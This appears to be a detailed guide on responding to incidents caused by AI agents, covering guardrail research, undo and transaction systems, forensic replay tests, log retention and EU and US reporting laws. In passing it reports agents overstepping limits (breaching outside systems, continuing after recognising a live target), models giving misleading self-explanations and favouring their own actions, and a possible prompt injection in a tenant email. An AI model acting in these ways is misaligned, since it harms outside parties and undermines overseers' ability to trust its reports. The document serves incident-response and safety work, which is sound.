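AIR checks an action only after it has run, so it can't recover what a single irreversible call has destroyed. At PocketOS, the check would have started after the volume and its backups were gone. Xiao and colleagues treat repair as not applicable in 18 of the 25 coding categories because they consider the harm irreversible. These categories contain 445 of the 567 coding incidents, or 78%. The share of incidents that are actually irreversible is probably lower, because these categories include faulty search patterns and other bugs that an agent could fix. They also include deleted files and sensitive files posted online, which AIR could not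 repair.

The paper's solution is the guardrail rule, which acts before the call but exists only after the first incident. In a separate test, the researchers ran the same sample of tasks three times and let AIR add or refine guardrail rules along the way.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Guardrail rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
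| Embodied | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Computer-use | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine rules stopped 54 coding incidents, so one rule can cover several similar tasks. But each round used the same tasks, so the test measures protection against repeated mistakes, not new ones. Broad rules can also block legitimate work. For example, the rule against copying system files into users' folders would stop someone from backing up a settings file.

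A team that can describe an incident well enough to write an AIR rule could often have blocked the action in advance. A check after the action is still useful when the harm isn't visible in the agent's plan, for example when nobody knows that a file contains passwords until the agent has copied it. For a permanent deletion, the team should write the blocking rule first.

### When an agent judges and repairs its own mistake

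In AIR, the model that takes an action also judges whether it was a mistake. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate an action as safer and more correct when it appears to be their own than when the same action has a neutral label. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated, which are the kind AIR checks.

AIR's detection rates were high despite this, probably because each rule describes the harm the model has to look for. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the agent's reasoning and may become less reliable on complex tasks. They propose that the agent report its confidence and pass doubtful cases to a person or a second check, but their experiments don't test this.

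A missing fact can also make a check difficult. Suppose an AIR rule requires the agent that deleted the payroll volume to check whether the volume was in use. The agent's old inventory still suggests that it wasn't. The agent can query the storage system, but the volume is gone. The check would need a record from before the deletion, such as the last connection to the volume.

Repairs also failed more often and took about 30% longer when the agent had to work out the steps itself. Without the remediate part of the rules, the repair rate fell from 92.3% to 81.0% for the embodied agent and from 97.7% to 76.6% for the computer-use agent. The 97.7% figure excludes the three incidents that AIR missed, so the gap for the computer-use agent is probably somewhat smaller.

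*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies repair alone, assuming that the harm has already been detected. The researchers built 50 tasks that start after an agent has caused damage and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They judged that the unaided agent performed poorly, making slow or unsafe repairs. In another version, the system generated ten plans for each task, and a small model trained on 1,130 human comparisons chose one. The researchers estimate that people would prefer the resulting repair to the unaided one 67% of the time, but this does not measure how often the repair worked.

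People also disagreed about what a good repair is. When two people compared the same pair of repair plans, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). People generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. That preference makes sense for a misplaced file, but perhaps not for a database when the full extent of the damage is unknown.

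Some of the damage in these tasks could not be undone. In one task, an agent shared a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. It then deleted the message, checked who still had access, posted the file in the right channel and told the people concerned. This was about as good as a repair can be, but anyone who had already opened the spreadsheet had seen the data.

It is therefore reasonable to let an agent carry out a short, prepared repair whose result another program can verify, such as deleting a copied file. Letting it invent a repair is riskier, because it may still have the false information that caused the mistake.

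### Incidents nobody foresaw

Xiao and colleagues wrote 80 rules by hand from the risk descriptions in the test collections, then tested AIR on tasks from those collections. The results show how well AIR handles incidents that someone expected. Xiao and colleagues say that a substantially different risk usually needs another rule.

The researchers also had GPT-5 write the rules from a description of the agent and its tools, three example rules and some of the risky tasks. Nobody corrected the rules it wrote.

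| Model-written rules | Coding agent | Embodied agent | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 84.6% | 96.0% | 88.6% |
| Repair | Not applicable | 88.8% | 84.6% |
| Prevention of repeats | 91.0% | 90.2% | 89.7% |

The repair rates seem to count only detected incidents. As a share of all incidents, they would be about 85% and 75%, compared with 94% and 91% for the hand-written rules. Some model-written rules were too narrow, such as one that covered a metal fork in a microwave but no other metal object. Others specified repairs that were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file without a copy. Model-written rules save labour, but this test can't show whether a model would foresee a new kind of incident, because GPT-5 had seen examples of the risky tasks.

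The incidents also differ from context failures. In many coding tasks, the agent was instructed to do something risky, and several browser tasks involved phishing or fraud. An agent that deletes the wrong customer accounts because a request was ambiguous would need a rule about what the user meant. AIR can express such a rule in plain language, but the tests provide little evidence of how well it would work.

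### How many tools have an undo

A reliable undo would reduce the need to predict each error, because it would work whatever the cause of the mistake. It is still rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory and state, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works, and rollback of effects on outside systems in even fewer.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classified 536 tools that agents can reach through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to other programs. They rated 333 as having no effect on outside systems. Of the other 203, they rated 31 as exactly restorable and 18 as compensable, meaning that a further action leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost. They rated 39 as hard to recover from and 115 (57%) as irreversible, mostly because these tools can disclose information or permanently destroy data.

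These are draft labels made with AI assistance. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a more serious class. The share of irreversible tools can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.8% for irreversible actions, because it doesn't reflect how often agents use each tool.

### Snapshots

A snapshot records the state of a system so that software can return to it. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that takes a snapshot after each of the agent's actions. DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files and puts an empty layer on top to collect later changes. It also keeps a frozen copy of the running program, because the program may fail if its memory refers to files that no longer exist. To restore a snapshot, DeltaBox removes the newer layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy.

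| System | Taking a snapshot | Going back |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |

DeltaBox takes its snapshots while the agent waits for the model's next output, so they cause no extra delay. The researchers designed it for agents that try many solutions to a programming problem, and they measured speed, not the repair of harmful mistakes. For incident response, the difference between two milliseconds and half a second hardly matters when detection takes seven seconds or more. The main benefit is that a team can take a snapshot after every action without slowing the agent, then go back to just before the mistake and lose little other work.

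DeltaBox restores only what is inside the sandbox, and even there it does not restore files outside the project folder it manages. It does not undo a database write, an email or a payment. It could not have restored the PocketOS volume, which was stored at Railway.

Restoring an earlier state can also make the agent repeat its mistake. The agent resumes with no record of what went wrong, and if the old inventory was in its context at that point, restoring brings it back. *AgentRewind* (2026) addresses the missing record by restoring the context and environment together while keeping a memory of the failed attempt, but someone still has to supply the fact the agent lacked.

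### Transactions

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) extends all-or-nothing database transactions to an agent's tool calls. It runs reversible calls immediately and records how to reverse them. It stores changes that can wait, such as edits to local files, until the end. It also holds irreversible calls, such as emails, and tells the agent they are queued.

Suppose an agent books a hotel, a flight and a car, then writes a confirmation email. If only the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other two in reverse order and discards the email. If all three succeed, it sends the email once any earlier work on the same bookings has finished.

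The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out. In each case, a tool had failed, the information was out of date or the task had ended for another reason.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and repeating failed calls | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with email in the wrong class | 300 |

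Every method also delivered all 500 valid emails. Two older designs matched Atomix's zero after the researchers wrote special code for the email tool. The result with the wrong class shows how much depends on the developer's description of each tool.

Atomix was less impressive at finishing tasks. When 30% of tool calls in a simulated shop had a technical fault, it completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving errors behind. Restoring a saved state and repeating the failed calls completed 16 of 30 (53%), and the other methods completed 0% to 7%.

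For context failures, the main limitation of Atomix is that something has to cancel the transaction. An agent that changes addresses using an outdated file gets no error, so Atomix would make the changes final and release the emails. Mohammadi and colleagues leave judgements about content to an optional check that a company can add before the final step. Atomix cancels a transaction if another task has changed a value the agent read, but only if that change also went through Atomix, so it would not detect a payroll clerk writing directly to a volume.

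A transaction with two irreversible calls can also end half finished. If a payment goes out and the email after it fails, Atomix can only record which one succeeded.

### Compensating actions and later work

A compensating action reverses the effect of an earlier one, for example by cancelling a booking. *SagaLLM* (2025) builds on the saga pattern, a 1987 database technique that splits a long task into small steps and pairs each with a compensating action. According to *POLAR* (2026), the STRATUS system has an undo agent that keeps a list of executed actions and reverses them.

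The compensating action can fail too, for instance when the agent is allowed to create an order but not to cancel it. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) also points out that a call may have taken effect even if it returned an error, which is another reason to check the receiving system before reversing anything.

Undo can also destroy other people's work. In small tests, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, let a second writer change it, and then tried to remove the agent's edit. Each test gave the same result on all four versions of the file.

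| Method | Later change in another paragraph | Later change on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole file | Erases the later work | Erases the later work |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Merge the versions | Removes only the agent's edit | Leaves the file alone |

The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, and someone added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but lost the row. A check that only compared the database with its earlier state would have reported a perfect recovery.

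A safer method reverses a change only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote. Waghmare and Sufi tried this on single database records. The method restored the old value if nobody had changed the record since, and otherwise left the record alone. For the agent with the outdated address file, it would restore the addresses the agent overwrote but keep any corrections customers had since phoned in. Waghmare and Sufi made the changes one after another, so their tests don't show what happens if a customer phones while the undo is running.

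## Investigation, repair, restart and notification

Undoing the agent's action can restore the data, but it doesn't fix the cause of the mistake. To find the cause, investigators reconstruct what was in the agent's context when it acted and look for the text that led to the harmful call.

### The records an investigation needs

SC Media lists six records that ordinary incident response usually doesn't collect. In the payroll case, they might contain the following.

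| Record | Contents in the payroll case |
|---|---|
| Prompt and context | The request, the standing instructions and the three-week-old inventory |
| Tools and capabilities | The deletion tool, and a tool for looking up a volume's last write |
| Action log with decision trace | Each call, its parameters and the storage system's reply |
| Authority and delegation | The scheduler that started the run and the administrator who approved it |
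| Outputs and their onward effects | The deleted volume and the salary run that failed on Friday |
| Configuration snapshot | The versions of the model, harness, prompt and permissions on that day |

The first record, the model's input, can be missing without anyone noticing, because a harness may log every tool call but not the input. A saved chat can't replace it. After compaction, a user can still scroll back to the message "do not publish", although the model has received only a summary that omits it. The harness therefore has to save each input exactly as it sent it to the model.

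Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) also recommends keeping the messages between agents if several shared the work. The US practices, as the National Law Review summarises them, also cover sandbox and network logs, the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and intermediate versions from training. A company that rents its model can't save the weights, but it can record the exact version and ask the vendor how long that version will stay available.

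At least one record should come from outside the agent's reach. The TechRadar article recommends the receiving system's own log. If the harness log contains one deletion and the storage system's log contains two, either the harness repeated the call or something else made the second one.

### Finding the step where the run went wrong

A decision trace lists, for each step, what the agent had available, what it selected and what came back. It leaves out the model's internal reasoning, which most commercial systems don't expose. SC Media advises investigators to start from the harm and work backwards to the point where the run departed from what the operator expected. The payroll run might have ended like this:

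| Call | New in the context | What the agent requested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The task of deleting unused volumes | A search for the storage inventory | The inventory from three weeks ago |
| 13 | The old inventory, with volume 7 listed as unused | The size of volume 7 | 400 gigabytes |
| 14 | The size | Deletion of volume 7 | Volume deleted |

The harm happened at call 14, but the run went wrong at call 12. Investigators can check each step by asking whether a careful person with only the text the model had would have done the same. If so, the fault lies further back. If not, the model misread or overlooked something at that step. Here a careful person might have noticed the inventory's date and looked up the last write, so the agent's failure to check is a second cause. The investigation then continues outside the run. For example, an administrator may have saved the new inventory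 in a folder that the search tool doesn't cover.

SC Media names three common points of divergence: a misread parameter, a poor choice of tool, and truncation that removes a safety constraint. Investigators can look for a lost instruction by comparing the last input before each compaction with the first input after it.

For long runs, software has to align the records, and another model can pick out suspicious steps. The US agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them, presumably because related models may miss the same errors. They also advise operators to investigate similar agents, such as any whose search returned the same outdated inventory.

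### Why an agent's explanation is not evidence of the cause

An agent's account of its own mistake, such as the PocketOS agent's confession, may be wrong about the cause.

Researchers distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces a reader, from a faithful one, which reflects the process that produced the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive but omit what influenced the model. Researchers can't observe that process directly, so they measure faithfulness indirectly, and different methods can lead to different conclusions.

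*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their own outputs are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, partly because sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, may lead models to produce coherent but misleading rationales. If an owner asks "why did you ignore my rule?", the agent may confess to ignoring it even if compaction had removed the rule before the agent acted.

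*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' self-explanations help an observer predict how the models will behave on related inputs, which is how the paper defines faithfulness. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, found that training models specifically for faithfulness made their explanations more faithful on three classification tasks. That result may not apply to an agent that has not had this training and is explaining why it deleted a storage volume. An agent's explanation is also weaker evidence if someone requests it in a new session or after another compaction, because the model then writes it without the context in which it acted.

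Reasoning the model wrote before the action is more useful, since it was part of the run. SC Media still advises treating such summaries as a supplement, because nobody has verified that they match the actual computation.

Investigators can still use the agent's explanation as a hypothesis to test. If the agent writes that it assumed the volume was a test copy, they can check whether anything in its context supported that assumption, and whether correcting the assumption changes what the agent does.

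### The replay test

In a replay test, investigators load the saved context from just before the deletion and let the model choose its next action, using the same model version and settings. Simulated tools record the request without carrying it out. They repeat the test many times with the original context and many times with the missing fact restored as the only change.

Investigators should restore the fact in the form the agent would normally have seen, because a warning at the end of the context that payroll uses volume 7 would be much harder to overlook than one line in a long inventory. In this invented example, they replace the old inventory with the current one. They use a third version to check that the newer date alone didn't make the agent more careful.

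| Inventory in the context | Runs in which the agent requested the deletion |
|---|---|
| Three weeks old, volume 7 listed as unused | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Current, volume 7 listed as in use | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Current, but with volume 7 changed back to unused | 13 of 20 (65%) |

The outdated line about volume 7 very probably contributed to the deletion. If the line made no difference, a gap as large as 14 against 3 would arise by chance in only about 1 in 1,000 such tests.

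Smaller tests are much less reliable. With five runs of each version, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 4 against 1 about one time in five. A single replay is very weak evidence. Even with the original context, the agent leaves the volume intact in 30% of runs, so one harmless run with the current inventory could easily be luck. *From Plausible to Actionable* makes the same point about research on explanations, because identical inputs can lead to different outputs.

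The 3 deletions that happened with the current inventory suggest that keeping the inventory up to date would not be enough, and that the company also needs a control that blocks the call.

If the current inventory had led to 13 deletions instead of 3, investigators would have to look for another cause. They can test an ambiguous instruction by replacing "old accounts" with "accounts that customers have closed", and a suspected prompt injection by removing the planted text. If the agent deletes the volume in only 1 of 20 replays of the original context, the incident may have been a rare outcome, and investigators would need more than a hundred runs of each version to learn much about the cause.

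The test can show that a fact would have changed the agent's choice, but not why the fact was missing. It also requires a complete copy of the context and the same model. If the vendor has replaced the model, a replay shows only how the new model behaves.

### How long to keep the logs

TechRadar's article describes 90 days as a typical period for keeping audit logs, which is barely enough for incidents like those at the laboratories. Anthropic discovered its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police after 72 days, when logs from the day of the tip would have had 18 days left. OpenAI notified Services Australia 84 days after the Medicare intrusion, when logs of the intrusion would have had six days left. The article adds that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, by which time logs with a 90-day limit would have expired.

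A company will usually notice much sooner if its own database disappears. It needs the longer period for slow errors, such as wrong prices that build up over months, and for harm to outsiders.

A proposed US rule would require companies to keep records of reported incidents for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, but it would not preserve logs that expire before anyone discovers the incident.

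Storing full contexts for two years takes much less space if the harness saves only what changed at each step. Suppose a run makes 200 calls and its input gradually grows to 400 kilobytes. Saving every input in full takes about 40 megabytes, because each one repeats most of the one before. Saving only the changes takes about 0.4 megabytes. With 100 runs a day, two years of logs fill about 2.9 terabytes by the first method and 29 gigabytes by the second. The second method works only if the harness also records what each compaction removed.

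Privacy is the harder problem, since an agent's context may contain customers' letters or employees' salaries. The National Law Review advises companies to work out before an incident how to preserve evidence while meeting their retention schedules and privacy duties. A company could reasonably limit long-term storage of full contexts to agents that can delete data, pay money or contact outsiders. As soon as someone suspects an incident, the team should suspend automatic deletion of the relevant logs.

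### Repairing every effect

SC Media recommends listing the agent's direct actions first, then following each one through the automated systems that reacted to it. Suppose the agent that overwrote two customer addresses a second ran for ten minutes. The list might look like this:

| Effect | Repair | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 wrong addresses in the database | Restore the earlier values | Compare every record with the database's history |
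| 1,200 emails announcing a change of address | Send a correction | Look for failed deliveries and replies |
| 300 wrong addresses copied to the warehouse | Repeat the import from the repaired database | Compare the two systems |
| 40 parcels sent to the wrong places | Ask the carrier to redirect them, or send replacements | Confirm delivery with the customers |
| A note in the agent's memory that the outdated file is correct | Delete the note | Inspect the first input of a test run |

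If a copy of the earlier state exists, restoring it is the best option. Otherwise, the company can compensate, as with the replacement parcels. If a stranger has already opened a parcel containing a customer's medicine, the company can't restore the customer's privacy or fully compensate for its loss, and has to tell the customer what happened.

Responders need to pause automatic emails before restoring the 1,200 addresses, because the restoration would otherwise send another 1,200 emails. They also need to repair the database before the warehouse, or the next import will bring the wrong addresses back.

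Checking a sample of the restored data can miss many errors. If someone checks 60 of the 1,200 records and finds no errors, up to about 60 records (5%) could still be wrong. A program can compare all 1,200 with the backup in seconds, but it can't tell whether the backup itself was right. Someone who knows the data should also compare it with an independent source. For a payroll volume, they could check last month's total against the bank statement.

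### Conditions for a restart

The US practices tell operators to rebuild from verified versions of the model weights, harness code, tool configurations and container images (packaged copies of the software). This protects against changes an agent made to its own environment. After a context failure, though, all of these may have been correct from the start, so the team also has to verify what goes into the context, including the inventory, the documents the search tool covers and any notes the agent saved for itself.

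The practices call for checking, before the restart, that the monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown mechanisms work. In a test run, a team can attempt a forbidden deletion, confirm that the permissions block it and that an alert reaches the person on duty, and then time the stop control.

The agencies also recommend checking that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A program sends the recorded calls to the new control in a test environment, and the team sees whether the control blocks the deletion. The model doesn't have to choose again, as it does in the replay test for causes. Unlike a fixed rule, a model-based monitor may give different answers in different replays. Even if it catches the incident in 20 replays out of 20, it could still miss up to about 14% of such cases.

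Replaying the original incident is a weak test of a control that the team designed with that incident in mind. A better test includes variations, such as a different volume or a day-old inventory, as well as last month's legitimate deletions. If a rule blocks the payroll deletion but also 120 of 300 legitimate ones, staff will soon switch it off.

If a vendor runs the agent, its assurance that it has fixed the model is only a first step, according to the TechRadar article. The customer should run its own replay and review every permission again before turning the agent back on. The agencies also warn, mainly for laboratories, that recovery from an incident during a model's training must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect later.

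Some risk will remain, and under the practices, operators should document the recovery decision and the risk they accepted. The entry for the storage agent could read: "The look-up cannot detect a volume that a department has reserved but not yet used. The finance director accepts this risk until March 1, with a seven-day hold on all deletions." The finance director is a better signatory than the agent's owner, who gains from the restart but would not bear the loss.

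### Telling the people affected

A company should first tell the people who can still limit the harm. If an agent has emailed a customer list to the wrong firm, that firm may be able to delete the message before anyone opens it.

The US practices call for notifying everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target. They also recommend sharing timelines and transcripts with the responders at those organizations. The recipient needs the times with their time zone, the accounts and network addresses the agent used, the data it read or changed, and confirmation that it has stopped. According to TechRadar, the practices say a laboratory should revoke only the credentials it controls, so the recipient has to cancel its own tokens and needs to know which ones.

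Waiting for a full explanation before notifying the recipient uses up time it may need. OpenAI had documented the Medicare intrusion four weeks before it emailed Services Australia. A short notice on the first day, marked as provisional, would let the recipient save its logs while the investigation continues.

Lawyers may prefer to disclose less. Legal 500's article warns that a rogue AI incident can create liability for the organisation that developed or deployed the agent, as well as for the external target. The National Law Review notes that the US practices do not address legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court, and suggests having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate. A company can keep its legal analysis confidential and still send the recipient the facts it needs. Companies can settle this more easily in contracts beforehand, and the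 TechRadar article recommends notification terms for every agent vendor.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

Some reporting laws apply when an incident has certain effects, and others apply when someone acted without authority. An agent's honest mistake is much more likely to fall under the first type.

Under the EU's NIS2 directive, which covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health, whether an incident must be reported depends on its actual or potential effect. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. An organisation has to report it if it has caused or could cause severe operational disruption, financial loss, or damage to people or companies. The directive's *Preamble 101 to 110* provides for the first report to indicate,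 where applicable, whether the organisation suspects unlawful or malicious acts, which suggests that incidents not caused by an attack also count.

The organisation sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report one month after that notification. If a hospital discovers at 1 p.m. on Monday that an agent has deleted its appointments, the early warning is due by 1 p.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 1 p.m. on Thursday. On Tuesday the hospital may not yet know whether a prompt injection or an old file caused the deletion, and it can say so in the early warning.

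If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report instead, and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident. Trust service providers, such as companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures, are an exception and have only 24 hours for the notification, according to *Chapter IV*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the rules. The authority should respond to an early warning within 24 hours where possible, and include guidance if the organisation asks for it. Under the preamble, reporting should not draw resources away from handling the incident, so the engineer who is stopping the agent shouldn't also have to fill in the form.

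The same hospital would probably need to make a second report under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach expressly includes accidental destruction, loss and disclosure. An organisation must normally tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

Makers of products with digital elements have a similar duty. According to a 2025 overview by the law firm Taylor Wessing, it starts on September 11, 2026 and sets the same reporting deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and one month for severe incidents that affect a product's security. This could matter to a software company whose coding agent puts a serious fault into an update.

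Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A provider develops a system or markets it under its own name, so a company that only uses an agent is usually not one. A serious incident can be a malfunction with no attacker involved, but it must lead to serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that misreads a rule and rejects every job applicant over 50 might cause such an incident, but one that empties a mailbox almost certainly wouldn't.

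The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident no later than 15 days after the provider or the system's user becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so it should save an unaltered copy and talk to the authorities before starting repairs.

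Sources disagree about when this duty begins. The online copy of Article 73 gives August 2, 2026. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives two later dates in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*: December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The confusion comes from the AI Omnibus, a July 2026 law that amended the Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to those later dates. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says duties the Omnibus didn't specifically address keep their original dates.

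The later dates are probably right in practice. The postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk, so Article 73 doesn't cover any. On this reading, no company has to file an Article 73 report in December 2026.

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes the duty for high-risk systems. Laboratories are in a different position because Article 55 of the Act separately covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

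### Reporting duties in the United States

The broadest US federal duty to report incidents is still pending. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022, companies in 16 sectors will have to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. Infosecurity Magazine quotes an estimate that this will cover 316,000 organisations. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and MeriTalk (2026) reports that it was still under review on November 11. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Until then, federal civilian agencies have to report incidents under existing requirements, while most other organisations can choose whether to report to CISA.

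Whether an agent's action is a reportable incident under CIRCIA depends on whether the agent had lawful authority. CIRCIA's definition of an incident, as the National Law Review quotes it, includes the phrase "without lawful authority" but omits the general federal definition's alternative, which covers breaches of company policy. If an agent deletes its own company's database, the company can therefore argue that it has nothing to report. If the agent enters another organisation's system, it lacks that authority, and the other organisation may well have to report the incident. The final text could still change this.

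Other federal duties are already in force. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* lists deadlines of 72 hours for defence contractors and four days for publicly traded companies, which report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC deadline is four business days after the company determines that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2023, it said that an accidental occurrence can count as an incident even without malicious activity.

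Every US state also has a law on data breaches. These laws generally apply when someone acquires certain personal data without authorisation, so they are more likely to cover a disclosure than a deletion. Since January 2026, a California law has also required developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law covers only narrow categories of incident, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and would exclude almost all context failures.

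The table shows how the main duties apply to two mistakes that involved no attacker. The answers are an interpretation of the rules, and a court or authority could disagree.

| Duty | An agent deletes the customer database | An agent emails the customer list to the wrong firm |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Yes, if the disruption or loss is severe | Yes, if it could cause considerable damage to customers |
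| GDPR | Yes, unless a risk to customers is unlikely | Yes, unless a risk to customers is unlikely |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Probably not before December 2027, and then only for high-risk systems | The same |
| CIRCIA, once in force | Probably not | Unclear, since the agent had permission to send email |
| SEC | Yes, if material | Yes, if material |
| State breach laws | Usually not | Usually yes, if the list includes protected details such as account numbers |

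Near-misses fall outside most of these duties. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal reports to an authority from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge. The US practices invite operators to share near-misses voluntarily with NIST and the NSA after making any mandatory reports. Reports under these practices should describe and explain the agent's unsanctioned actions, which a form designed for break-ins may not cover. For example, CISA's new form of November 9 includes questions about malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats, according to MeriTalk. A company that reports an agent's mistake on such a form should attach the decision trace and the results of any replay test.

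## Playbooks for four kinds of failure, and how to rehearse them

An investigation can take days, but the person who receives the alert needs instructions that fit on one page. Each of the four run sheets here covers one kind of context failure at an invented company. They contain only what differs, so responders still have to save evidence, look for sub-agents and make any legally required reports.

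The responder picks a sheet based on the alert, not the cause. This choice may be wrong, so the last line of each sheet gives a sign that the responder has picked the wrong one.

### A mail agent that has stopped asking first

In this invented case, a letting agency's mail agent writes replies to tenants. The office manager told it to show her every reply before sending it. Compaction dropped that rule, and the agent now sends replies without showing her.

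| Time | Run sheet |
|---|---|
| Alert | The mail server reports a reply without a matching approval |
| First minute | Freeze outgoing mail from the agent's account, then interrupt the run |
| First ten minutes | The office manager decides which tenants need a phone call now |
| First hour | Compare the last input before compaction with the first one after it |
| First day | Send corrections, and make the mail server refuse any reply without an approval |
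| Wrong diagnosis if | The rule was still in the input when the agent sent the first unapproved reply |

The freeze comes first because the agency can cancel a queued reply but can't recall a sent one. Reminding the agent of the rule is a poor substitute for the freeze, since the next compaction could drop the rule again.

A person has to decide what to do about the tenants because the agent may have made them promises. If it offered someone a month's free rent, an engineer can't judge whether the agency should honour the offer. Clearing the agent's conversation won't help either. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out that resetting the message history doesn't undo what an agent has already written to other systems.

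If the rule was still in the input, the agent may have read "show me every reply" as an instruction to copy the manager in. A tenant's email may also have contained planted instructions to answer at once, which would make this an attack.

### An infrastructure agent with last month's register

In another invented example, a pharmacy chain has an agent that deletes idle servers. The agent's register is a month old and lists one server as idle, but that server has handled repeat prescriptions since last week. The agent deletes it with one call. The hosting company keeps deleted servers for 24 hours.

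| Time | Run sheet |
|---|---|
| Alert | The prescription service fails within a minute of a deletion |
| First minute | Extend the hold on everything the agent deleted today, and block deletions by every agent that reads the register |
| First ten minutes | The head of pharmacy chooses between a fast restoration and a complete one |
| First hour | Compare the register in the agent's context with the hosting company's record at the time of the deletion |
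| First day | Correct the register, and check every deletion since it went out of date |
| Wrong diagnosis if | The agent's context also held a current record that showed the server in use |

Interrupting the run can't save this server, because the only harmful call has finished. The responder can still prevent the hold from expiring and stop another agent from deleting the next server on the list.

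Suppose restoring last night's backup would take 10 minutes but leave out today's prescriptions, while recovering the deleted server would take 40 minutes and lose nothing. An engineer knows how long each option takes, but not how an extra half hour without the service, or a missing prescription, could affect a patient.

The responder should also check the order of events. If the service failed shortly before the deletion, something else caused the failure.

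### A test agent connected to the live system

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an agent to test new booking software by making and cancelling imaginary appointments. The agent's notes describe the server as a test copy, but its configuration file contains the address of the live system, so the agent is filling real slots and cancelling real patients' appointments.

| Time | Run sheet |
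|---|---|
| Alert | The test account connects to a live address |
| First minute | Cut the test machine's network connection |
| First ten minutes | The booking manager decides whether to close online booking during the clean-up |
| First hour | Compare the environment in the agent's notes with the addresses and credentials it used |
| First day | Restore the cancelled appointments, remove the imaginary ones and call the patients affected |
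| Wrong diagnosis if | The agent had recorded that the system was live, and carried on |

Cutting the connection here leaves the hospital with only an unfinished test, though it would be drastic for an agent that serves customers. The cut also works whichever credentials the agent found. Correcting the notes during the run would be less reliable, because some of Anthropic's models continued after identifying a target as real.

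Closing online booking stops patients from choosing slots that may not exist, but it also turns away people who need an appointment. The booking manager can estimate both effects, and may prefer to close booking only for the clinics where the agent made changes.

If the agent had noted that the system was live, a corrected address isn't enough to justify a restart. The hospital then has to treat the case as a possible control incident and find out why the agent continued.

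### A refund agent told to "clear the backlog"

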